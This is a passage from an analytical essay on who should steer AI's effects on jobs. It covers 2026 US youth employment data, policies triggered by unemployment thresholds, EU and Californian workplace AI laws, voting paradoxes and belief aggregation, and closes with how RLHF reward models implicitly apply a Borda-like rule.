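These proposals answer the Economic Innovation Group and Smith to different degrees. Enforcing competition law doesn't depend on any forecast about jobs. Investing in AI for hospitals and schools does depend on one, but a hospital can try a tool on one ward and see how it affects staff before buying it for the rest. Its task is easier than an inventor's because it knows what it wants the tool for, but it still can't tell how the purchase will affect jobs elsewhere in the economy.

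The objection is hardest to answer for research. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments consider the likely effects on jobs when deciding which research to fund. The Economic Innovation Group replies that grant officials do not currently ask about these effects, and regards that as a crucial difference between funding research and micromanaging AI. Research comes long before anyone uses the result, so a forecast of its effect on jobs is likely to be little better than a guess.

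A government can use a tax to avoid choosing between inventions, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each group's welfare. The 2025 version of the paper by Korinek and Stiglitz includes a simple case in which robots can do exactly the same work as people. Wages then cannot rise above the cost of a robot, since firms would buy robots instead. A tax on robots raises both this limit and wages, but reduces output. In their model, the planner imposes no tax until the weight she gives workers relative to owners passes a certain threshold. Above that threshold, she sets a higher tax the more weight she gives workers.

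### Helping the people who lose their jobs

The Economic Innovation Group prefers helping displaced workers to steering technology, and supports this with the example of AT&T, which replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in the 1930s, when operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who had found new jobs tended to earn less. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did not suffer lasting harm, because other employers found work for them. The switches also led to the digital networks the world now relies on.

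The group concludes that the government was right not to stop the switches but should have done more for the operators. That seems correct if one counts everyone who has made a phone call since. A government that counted only the operators would have delayed the switches, so the choice of direction depends on how much weight the government gives to future generations, as well as to owners and workers. The operators also seem to have had no adequate compensation, which shows how easily a country can adopt a technology and neglect the people who lose from it.

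Korinek and Stiglitz do not think steering can replace such help for ever. They recommend steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term. As AI reduces the value of human work, steering at first becomes more useful, because workers have more to lose. Beyond a certain point it becomes less effective, and the 2026 version of their paper concludes that policy should then shift towards redistribution. Any steering that continues should aim more at people's well-being than at making their labour productive.

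### Who would do the steering?

Smith also objects that nobody has said who would be in charge, including Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in their book *Power and Progress*. He imagines a panel of experts encouraging some lines of research and discouraging others on little more than instinct, which would add noise to innovation without protecting anyone.

Korinek and Stiglitz name some candidates for steering AI. Inventors may be best placed to foresee what their inventions will do. Unions and works councils (bodies that represent employees within a company) can judge how a new tool affects staff. Governments pay for research and set taxes. None of this requires a panel of experts with power over the whole industry.

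But these candidates would consider different people's welfare. A union answers to its members and may care less about customers who want lower prices or unemployed people who want a job. An inventor may want to help the average worker but also has to satisfy investors. A government answers to its voters, not to workers abroad. Splitting the decision among them avoids giving any one group too much power, but then nobody has to consider everyone affected.

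Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, wants the public to decide. In Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*, he called for "collective, democratic choices" and warned that market forces might leave most citizens behind. Letting the public decide is better than leaving the choice to a panel of economists, who have no special claim to know how much a worker's gain should count. But it leaves open how to combine millions of different opinions on that question into a single policy.

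Smith and the Economic Innovation Group have a strong case against any office that would approve or reject inventions according to their predicted effect on jobs. Their case is much weaker against changing taxes that already favour machines, or against hospitals testing tools before they buy them. But somebody still has to pay for these milder measures. A government that taxes work less has to raise other taxes or cut spending. If it taxes machines instead, their owners pay, and if it taxes consumption, some of the workers it wants to help will pay part of the tax. Korinek wrote in 2019 that correcting the market in this way requires a political choice about which ethical values to apply.

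## Why is disagreement harder to manage when policy must keep pace with AI?

Choosing which values should guide AI policy takes time, and companies keep adopting AI in the meantime. A government without an agreed goal may have to debate its aims again whenever new figures come out. Uncertainty and conflicts of interest can also slow governments down, even when everyone has the same values.

### What central banks have and AI policy lacks

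The US Federal Reserve can change interest rates on the day its committee meets, partly because its goals are already set. In 1977 Congress told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and in 2012 the Fed defined stable prices as inflation of 2 per cent a year. If inflation rises to 4 per cent, committee members may argue about the cause and the remedy, but they don't have to debate whether 4 per cent is too high.

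The mandate still leaves some value judgments to members. It does not specify how much unemployment to accept in order to bring inflation down, so members who agree on the forecast can vote differently. But they are arguing about one interest rate, and they have to vote by the end of the meeting.

AI policy has no such mandate. Neither Congress nor the European Union has decided what share of national income should go to workers, or how fast an occupation may shrink before the government steps in. An official who learns that companies are hiring fewer young programmers has to ask both whether AI is the cause and whether it would be right to intervene. A single target would be hard to agree on, because some people want AI to preserve work and others want it to free them from work.

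### One economy, two readings

US data from 2026 supported both alarm and calm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the highly exposed group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

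The 19 per cent gap combines a fall and a rise. The three economists' summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), compares June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. If both groups started at 100, the first ended at 89, which is 19 per cent less than the second group's 110. A politician could truthfully cite either the 19 per cent gap or the 11 per cent fall.

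Yet unemployment was low and fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent a year later, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a study of German managers, lists Fairlie and Wu's *The early impacts of AI on employment among recent college graduates* (2026) among the papers that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves see no widespread job losses from AI across the economy.

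Unemployment can stay low despite a large employment gap among young workers because they are a small part of the labour force. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that about 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. At an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, that implies a labour force of about 172 million. Suppose that 3 million young people would have worked in exposed occupations without the gap. A 19 per cent shortfall would be 570,000 people. Even if none of them found other work, they would add only about a third of a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

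The November jobs report was also mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and 28 per cent of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. But because immigration has fallen and many people are retiring, some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

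People also disagree about whether AI caused the gap. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects remote work is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they account for remote work and higher interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

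*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in US government records. Early-career employment fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from the payroll sample, though Tucker's figures don't rule out other causes.

Even "exposed to AI" has several meanings. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of exposure. Some record what workers use AI for, while others estimate what it could do. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, the measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* also used five measures and found no clear signs of disruption.

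### Which figure should set off the alarm?

Faster statistics would help. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, on the theory that changes for some groups of workers can be an early sign of wider ones. Lichtenberg reports that it covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. The lab updates it every month.

Early figures can mislead, though. The November jobs report also revised the figures for September and October down by 78,000 jobs. In an autumn survey, the typical US employer planned to hire 2.4 per cent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring it planned to hire 5.6 per cent more, according to figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). A government that had launched an emergency programme after the first survey might have wanted to cancel it after the second.

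Waiting for better data can also be a mistake. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, warns that overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. How soon to act depends on how bad each mistake would be. If *F* is the cost of acting needlessly and *M* the cost of missing a real disruption, a government should act when:

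*Chance of real disruption > F ÷ (F + M)*

Someone who thinks a missed disruption is four times as bad as a needless programme should act once the chance of disruption exceeds 20 per cent, while someone who thinks a needless programme is four times as bad as a missed disruption should wait until it exceeds 80 per cent. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, they disagree about whether to act even though they agree about the evidence.

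Part of that disagreement is factual, since accountants can estimate what a programme costs. But people also have to judge how bad it is for a 23-year-old to start a career two years late, compared with higher taxes for everyone else. They make the same kind of judgement when they choose an indicator. The overall unemployment rate counts every unemployed person equally, while an alarm tied to the 19 per cent gap would give extra weight to people at the start of their careers.

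### Policies that start automatically

One way to avoid arguing during a crisis is to agree on a trigger beforehand. Anthropic (2026) proposed this in its *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, which links policies to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Some of the proposed policies |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
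| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who cannot find a first job, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and a universal basic income among the options to study |

The US unemployment rate is 4.0 per cent, well below the second level. With a labour force of 172 million, about 10 million more people would have to become unemployed before the rate reached 10 per cent. Anthropic sells AI and would lose business if governments slowed AI adoption, so it has an interest in a high threshold for such rules. It says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, but it gives no numbers for them.

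The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether a disruption is temporary. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by entrenching the link between income and employment. Officials would therefore have to decide whether to keep that link, which is the same question that divides people over jobs and guaranteed incomes.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls exploratory, suggests a similar idea. Benefits would expand automatically when disruption from AI crossed preset thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*.

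Governments could start with unemployment insurance, which already exists. In the United States it usually lasts 26 weeks, and Congress has repeatedly extended it in recessions. The economist Jonathan Gruber, quoted in MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, favours automatic triggers for these extensions because they would spare people the uncertainty. He thinks they would cost little more than the present system, since Congress extends benefits anyway. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers this tested programme to a universal basic income, which would need new infrastructure and agreement on who qualifies.

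Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that unemployment insurance was designed for temporary job loss, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work an economy needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap for young workers comes mainly from companies hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them, and someone who has never had a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance. Anthropic's plan would pay people in this position, but only once unemployment reached around 10 per cent, so the group with the clearest sign of harm today would have to wait for the rest of the labour market to get much worse.

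With a trigger, people have the argument earlier, before anyone knows who will need the money, which may make it easier to settle. But someone still has to choose the indicator and the threshold, and a legislature can repeal the trigger before it is used.

### Acting before the effects are clear

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and firms depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

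The hiring of beginners shows how this could happen with AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. On the whole, they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Yet they thought it important for people to check AI's work, and more so when the tasks were complex. If firms hire too few beginners now, they may lack experienced staff to do that checking later. The shortage might take ten years to become obvious, and training replacements would then take about as long.

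Collingridge's dilemma arises from uncertainty alone, so even a ruler with complete power and perfectly clear values would face it. Value disagreement makes it worse, because people who fear different mistakes want different amounts of proof before they act, as with the thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent.

He proposed favoring decisions that are easy to correct. A bank that introduces a voice bot could, for example, keep a small team of trained agents in case the bot works poorly. People who doubt that anyone can steer AI might accept this approach, because it does not depend on predicting which inventions will succeed. But keeping a fallback costs money, and the bank has little reason to pay for it if most of the benefit goes to its staff or its competitors.

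### Waiting for the other side to pay

People may agree that something must be done and still delay it because each group wants another to bear the burden. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) used this idea to try to explain why governments let budget deficits and inflation continue long after it is clear that they must stop. In the paper's model, which economists call a war of attrition, two groups both want the problem solved, but the one that gives in first bears the larger share of the cost. Neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

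Suppose AI companies and the owners of other businesses agree that displaced workers need a fund costing 10. The group that gives in first pays 8 and the other pays 2, so outlasting the other side saves a group 6. When each month of delay costs a group 0.5, it should wait another month if the chance that the other side gives in during that month is above about 8 per cent (0.5 ÷ 6). If they had to split the cost equally, neither would save anything by waiting.

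This kind of delay requires a conflict of interest and uncertainty about the other side's patience, but not different values. Both groups may want the fund equally and agree about what a fair society looks like. Different values can prolong the delay, though, because a group that considers the 8–2 split unjust may hold out even after waiting has become more expensive than paying.

In the model, agreement comes sooner when delay is more painful. Rapid job losses from AI might therefore end a stalemate that slower losses would not, but by then many of the people the fund was meant to protect would already have lost their jobs.

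### Why a majority can reject a policy that benefits it

A government can also fail to act because voters do not know whether they would gain from a policy. *Resistance to Reform* (Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, 1991) explains how this happens with reforms such as free trade, but the argument also applies to AI.

Imagine 100 voters and a proposal to tax automation and spend the money on schools and care homes. Forty voters work in schools and care homes, and know they will each gain 0.2. The other 60 work in offices. The tax will save some of their jobs but lead some employers to close, so that 20 of them will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2. None of the 60 knows which group they will be in, so each expects on average:

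*(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60 ≈ −0.07*

All 60 vote no, and the proposal fails 60 to 40. Yet 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it, and total gains would have exceeded total losses by 4. If the government had introduced the tax anyway, 60 people would have found they were better off and voted to keep it.

The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If voters adopt a policy hoping to gain and most of them turn out to lose, they can repeal it. Voters therefore get rid of bad policies they have tried but never discover some good ones, which biases them towards the status quo.

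Nobody in the example disagrees about values. Each voter may care only about their own income, and the office workers vote no purely because of uncertainty. If they instead cared as much about everyone else's income as about their own, they would vote yes, because the proposal would raise total income.

Compensation could also save the tax, but only if the office workers trusted that it would be paid. If the 40 sure winners promised slightly more than 0.1 to each person who loses, the office workers would expect to gain on average. The promise would cost the sure winners about half of their gains. But once the tax was in force, the 60 winners could outvote the 40 losers and cancel the payments. Office workers who foresaw this would still vote no. A trial period would not reassure them either, because they can foresee that a majority would vote to make the tax permanent.

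A country that rejects a trade agreement more or less keeps the economy it has, but voters who reject an AI policy do not keep their present jobs, because companies go on automating. The gains and losses in the example are therefore relative to a future without the tax. Voters who compare life under the tax with their lives today will think the tax is worse than it is.

### What parliaments propose

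Parliaments have so far said little about compensating people who lose from AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words connected with AI and automation in many languages, which narrowed the set to 19,411 speeches. They used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that were about AI and work, and to record whether each presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted governments to do.

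The model did not see which party a speaker belonged to. When a human coder checked 538 speeches, the model agreed in almost 98 per cent of cases about whether a speech concerned AI and work. It was somewhat less reliable at identifying the proposed responses, which fell into four groups:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI |
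| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker voice, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

The parties disagreed first about what AI means for work, and then about what to do. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that expressed a view presented AI as a threat. Of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 per cent presented it as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats spoke of threats and opportunities about equally often.

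These views largely match the policies the parties supported. The radical left most often called for regulation, while parties on the right mostly favoured investment and wider use of AI. Greens were split evenly between the two, and social democrats leaned towards investment. All of them discussed training to a similar extent, perhaps because it suits both people who want to speed up AI and people who want to protect workers from it.

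The radical right's optimism is surprising, since earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. Its politicians mostly linked AI to national strength and competitiveness. Parties seem to fit AI into arguments they already make, so the conflict in parliament may not match the conflict among voters.

Ideology does not explain all the differences between parties. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Ministers are responsible for economic growth and may not want to sound helpless, though the study cannot show that taking office changes what politicians say.

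The scarcity of compensation matters because adequate payments could make some disputes about AI's direction unnecessary. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose from AI may not yet form a large enough group to demand compensation. That fits the example of the 100 voters, in which the future losers did not know they would lose. Politicians might also find it easier to promise investment than to say who should pay.

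What members say in speeches may differ from the laws they pass, and they may discuss compensation in welfare debates without mentioning AI. AI and work is also still a small subject, accounting for about 0.6 per cent of speeches in early 2026, up from 0.2 per cent in 2023 (calculated by multiplying the study's figures). Visible job losses could quickly change what politicians propose.

### A European delay and a Californian compromise

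Agreement on a law does not guarantee that it takes effect on time. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI used to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk. Companies were to meet duties such as human oversight and record-keeping from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law took effect and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028.

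The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. It first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around.

The delay was therefore due more to unfinished preparation than to a new dispute about values. Some value choices may have contributed, because setting a standard for recruitment software requires deciding how much error or bias is acceptable. Interests also differed, since the delay gives companies that sell or use such systems 16 more months to prepare but makes job applicants and employees wait that much longer for protection.

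California reached agreement on workplace AI rules by narrowing them. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a "No Robo Bosses Act" that covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. In September 2026, he signed an act with the same name that covers only discipline and dismissal and excludes independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It takes effect in July 2027, at least 18 months after the veto.

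*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a statement from the governor's office, says employers may no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on an AI system must have a person confirm the output, using evidence such as personnel records or witness interviews. It must also tell the employee that it used the system. If the person finds the output inaccurate or cannot confirm it, the employer may not use it.

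The act regulates how employers dismiss people, but not how many they may dismiss. A company could replace an entire department with software as long as it followed the rules. This narrow scope probably made agreement easier, since someone who wants to preserve jobs and someone who welcomes automation can both object to a computer firing people without human review. But California has still not decided how much human work it wants to keep.

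Another of the new laws may at least improve the evidence. From January 2027, companies that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must say if AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause. They must list the jobs affected and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. These notices could become a useful indicator of AI's effects, but they will not count people whom companies never hired. If AI continues to affect young workers mainly by reducing hiring, the notices could show few layoffs caused by AI while the gap keeps growing.

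## Can a voting rule or formula combine conflicting values?

A government can always turn conflicting preferences into a decision by holding a vote or applying a formula. But no rule meets every reasonable requirement, and two sensible rules can select different policies from the same votes. When people also disagree about the facts, a formula can reject a policy that everyone supports.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

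Suppose a parliament with three equally large blocs can enable AI (E), enable it and compensate those who lose from it (C), or restrict it (R). The growth bloc ranks these options E, C, R because it wants as much AI as possible. The welfare bloc ranks them C, R, E because it would rather restrict AI than leave the losers with nothing. The work bloc ranks them R, E, C because it wants to keep people in work and fears that paying them to stay at home would make the loss of work permanent.

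If the parliament votes on two options at a time, E beats C with the votes of the growth and work blocs, C beats R with the votes of the growth and welfare blocs, and R beats E with the votes of the welfare and work blocs. Whichever option the parliament adopts, two thirds of its members would rather have one of the others.

The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the speaker first puts E against C and then the winner against R, R wins. Starting with C against R leads to E, and starting with R against E leads to C. A speaker who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three policies without changing anybody's mind.

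### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. He asked what we should expect of any procedure that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains his conditions, which amount to the following:

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks it |
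|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works whatever consistent rankings people have | A rule that works only if opinions lie along one line |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking never goes round in a circle | Majority votes on pairs of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group | Following tradition whatever people want |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail | Letting one person decide |
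| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two | The Borda count |

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are three or more options.

The Borda count avoids circles but breaks the last condition. With three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. Suppose three members of a committee rank the options E, C, R and two rank them C, E, R. E gets eight points and C gets seven, so E wins. If the two members move R into second place, E drops to six points and C wins with seven. Nobody has changed their mind about whether E is better than C, but the group's ranking of the two has reversed. The two members could also do this on purpose, by pretending to like restriction more than they do.

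The theorem shows that each procedure fails for some combination of rankings, but many real combinations cause no trouble. It applies only to procedures that use nothing but rankings.

### Ways round the theorem

Majority voting works well when opinions are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line, such as R, C, E, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences then do not form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. For example, if the work bloc ranked R first, C second and E third, C would beat both of the others.

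The work bloc's actual ranking doesn't fit this line, because it puts the middle option last. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options makes a set of rankings like this one single-peaked. Each option is some bloc's last choice, so whichever one we put in the middle, some bloc likes it least.

This solution is only reliable if people's views happen to fall along a single line. AI policy raises at least two questions, how fast to go and who should gain, and people who agree on one may disagree on the other. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when voters care about more than one dimension, usually no policy beats all the others in a majority vote. Someone who controls the order of votes can then lead a majority from almost any policy to any other. Public discussions about AI might help if participants came to arrange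 the policies along the same line, even if they still preferred different ones.

Parliament could also ask how strongly people feel. Suppose the blocs rate each option from 0 to 10:

| | E | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bloc | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Welfare bloc | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Work bloc | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 14 |

C has the highest total, but the work bloc may care twice as much as the others about the outcome. If so, its ratings should be 6, 0 and 20, which raises R's total to 24 and makes R the winner. Parliament cannot tell from the ratings whether the work bloc cares more, because each bloc used its own scale. It would have to give each bloc a weight, as the planner does in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. People also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings if they know that parliament will add them up.

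In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for combining people's values by adding them up. He assumed that individuals and society all judge a risky option by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises his theorem, a society that also respects unanimous preferences must evaluate options in a utilitarian way, by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not specify what those weights should be.

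A third possibility is random dictatorship, in which parliament draws one member's name at random and adopts that member's favourite option. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule with this property.

A more elaborate rule, maximal lotteries, chooses among the options at random, using probabilities that no other option or lottery would beat on average in majority votes. In the example, each option gets a one-in-three chance, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time.

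Lotteries treat the blocs equally only until the draw. If chance picks R, the two thirds who prefer C still have to live with it. Repeating the draw every year would tend to even out the results, but companies and workers could not plan for a policy that might change so often. Lotteries make more sense for an AI system that answers millions of questions, because each answer has little effect on its own.

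### Agreement for opposite reasons

This section has so far assumed that everyone knows what each policy would do. But experts on AI and jobs disagree mainly about forecasts, so an aggregation rule also has to deal with conflicting beliefs.

Suppose a government is considering a plan for rapid automation. A campaigner who welcomes job losses, because she wants to free people from work, thinks the plan has a 90 per cent chance of causing them. A trade unionist who dreads job losses thinks the chance is only 10 per cent.

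| | Chance of job losses | Value if jobs go | Value if jobs stay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Unionist | 10% | −1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Average belief, average values | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the plan also lowers each person's payoff by 0.1. Both still expect to gain 0.7, so both support it. But a government that averages their beliefs and their values separately calculates an expected gain of −0.1 and rejects it.

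The government has a good case for refusing the plan. If jobs go, the campaigner gains 1 and the unionist loses 1. If jobs stay, the reverse happens. Their gains and losses cancel out either way, which leaves only the plan's cost. A government that counts them equally therefore knows, without any forecast, that the plan will leave them worse off in total. They both support it only because each expects to win. Still, by refusing, the government would deny two citizens something they both want.

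A more sophisticated way of averaging would not remove this conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never picks an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then come from a single member. In the example, the government could agree with both citizens by adopting the campaigner's forecast and values, but it would then ignore the unionist's.

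The problem can remain even when people's beliefs are imprecise. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to consider many forecasts and find some more plausible than others. The government may also leave some options unranked. A government that respects every unanimous preference still has to ignore somebody unless there is at least one forecast that everyone considers most plausible. If the campaigner's single best guess were 51 per cent and the unionist's 50 per cent, the problem would remain, even if each thought the other's guess almost as plausible.

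### Does unanimity always deserve respect?

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought it was a mistake to respect every unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life it considers backward. The other wants it because it expects only a little extra convenience, with no harm to a way of life it values. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the country's people agree to it.

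Mongin calls this spurious unanimity because the two groups share a preference but have opposite reasons for it. He argues that a decision-maker needs reasons and should draw them from the reasons people have. Here those reasons conflict, so the agreement gives the organisation no reason either to pay for the bridge or to oppose it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes the same point with the example of a duel. Each of two men values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six, so if both want to fight, at least one must be overestimating his chances. A society that respected every unanimous preference would still have to favour the duel.

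They propose a weaker demand. Society must be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members also agree on the probabilities involved. From this they prove that society's beliefs are a weighted combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a weighted combination of their values. The automation plan failed under this calculation with equal weights. They think the result matters politically because a ruling party that believed aggregation was impossible might feel free to ignore minorities. But the theorem allows any weights, including a weight of zero for some members, so protecting minorities requires a further condition.

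Averaging beliefs can also waste information, as Mongin shows with balls drawn from an urn. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the two balls were the same colour, and both say 10 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, but the right answer is 100 per cent. Someone who drew a black ball would have said 90 per cent, so both must have drawn white ones.

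If the two had shared their evidence first, they would have reached the right answer themselves. A government should therefore get its forecasters to share their evidence before it averages their forecasts. That will not always be enough, since the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups did this and still ended up with forecasts of 20 and 0.12 per cent.

The ordinary average of those two figures is about 10 per cent. The geometric average, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is about 1.7 per cent. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a reason to prefer the geometric average. He shows that, under mild conditions, a group can be fully rational in both its choices and how it learns from evidence only if it averages its members' values in the ordinary way and their beliefs geometrically.

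The difference matters for real-time steering, where new evidence keeps arriving. Both methods put the average of the campaigner's and the unionist's forecasts at 50 per cent. Suppose a report then appears that is nine times as likely if the plan will destroy jobs as if it won't. If the government updates the 50 per cent average, it gets 90 per cent. If the two citizens update their forecasts first, to about 99 and 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 74 per cent. The geometric average is 90 per cent whether the updating happens before or after the averaging. Its drawback is that if one member is completely certain that something won't happen, the group's forecast is zero.

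A government could instead keep a range of forecasts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies rules in which society holds a set of beliefs and must respect unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. But such a government may reach no verdict. For example, if it gave the campaigner's values 60 per cent of the weight, the plan would be worth +0.06 under her forecast and −0.26 under the unionist's.

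Mongin also says that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. In another version of the bridge story, both groups know that the bridge will bring convenience and destroy the old way of life. One group wants only the convenience and the other wants only the destruction, but both think the bridge is worth having on balance. He says this agreement does not show that the bridge is a good idea.

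Mongin separates the question of whether a policy is good from the democratic principle that people may decide for themselves. He thinks spurious agreement is a difficulty for the democratic principle, but not enough to overturn it. A compromise that people support for different reasons, such as California's law on dismissal by computer, can therefore be legitimate even if their agreement does not prove it wise.

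### How chatbots combine preferences

Companies that build chatbots already combine many people's preferences through a form of preference learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a scoring model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The scoring model normally has no information about who made which choice, so it cannot distinguish a thousand people who disagree from one person who keeps changing her mind.

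Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's place then depends on how often it beats the others, even if nobody chose that rule.

One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers welfare by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning the grant would then raise average welfare by 1.2 units. But users would prefer the answer that omits it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so a chatbot trained on those comparisons learns to leave it out.

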